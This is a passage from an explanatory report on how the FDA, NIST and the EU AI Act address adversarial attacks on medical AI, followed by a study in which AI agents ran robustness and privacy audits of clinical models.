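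A second document deals specifically with AI. The FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) as a draft in January 2025. Its list of threats includes model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to make a model give a wrong answer. The FDA put the final version on its B-list of lower priorities for fiscal year 2026. The document was still a draft on October 2, 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the following 12 months.

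NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary for manufacturers, gives developers and regulators a shared vocabulary for attacks and reviews the limits of defenses such as adversarial training and randomized smoothing.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit of these texts and the only one that will make protection against adversarial examples a legal duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use inputs designed to cause a mistake, which the article calls adversarial examples.

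An amendment called the Digital Omnibus set two start dates for these duties. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products that EU safety laws already cover, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as most diagnostic imaging software does. They start earlier, on December 2, 2027, for a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency triage of patients and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for health services. Some of the systems that Finlayson and colleagues worry about could fall under that list. The rules for devices may still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply directly.

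None of the four texts prescribes an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. A single budget would be hard to justify because the same value means different things for an 8-bit photograph and a 12-bit CT scan. But without a common test, each manufacturer chooses its own threat model, and one that tests with FGSM can report much better figures than one that uses AutoAttack. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make test results more comparable.

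### AI agents as auditors

Few hospitals have staff who can run these tests. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, examined whether AI agents could run them. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and a written specification, and had 40 turns at a command line to write the code, run four tests and report a combined score.

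The tests covered FGSM, a second attack that walks step by step toward the boundary between two answers, the accuracy of the model's stated probabilities, and whether an outsider could tell which patients were in the training data. There were six versions of the task, and each agent attempted each version three times:

| Agent | Successful runs | Cost of all 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | $12 |
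| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $27 |

GPT-4o's failures included stopping before writing a report, submitting an empty file and making an arithmetic error in the final score. The two successful agents cost less than a dollar per audit, so a hospital could afford to repeat the tests after every software update.

The clinical models classified breast tumors or predicted deaths in intensive care from tables of measurements, not images. The agents followed step-by-step instructions, and Eniolade devised both the task and the scoring scheme. A perfect result shows that an agent can carry out a specified audit correctly, but not that the audit is demanding enough. FGSM was the only gradient-based attack in the set, and the agents did not have to design adaptive attacks like those Tramèr and colleagues used against thirteen defenses.
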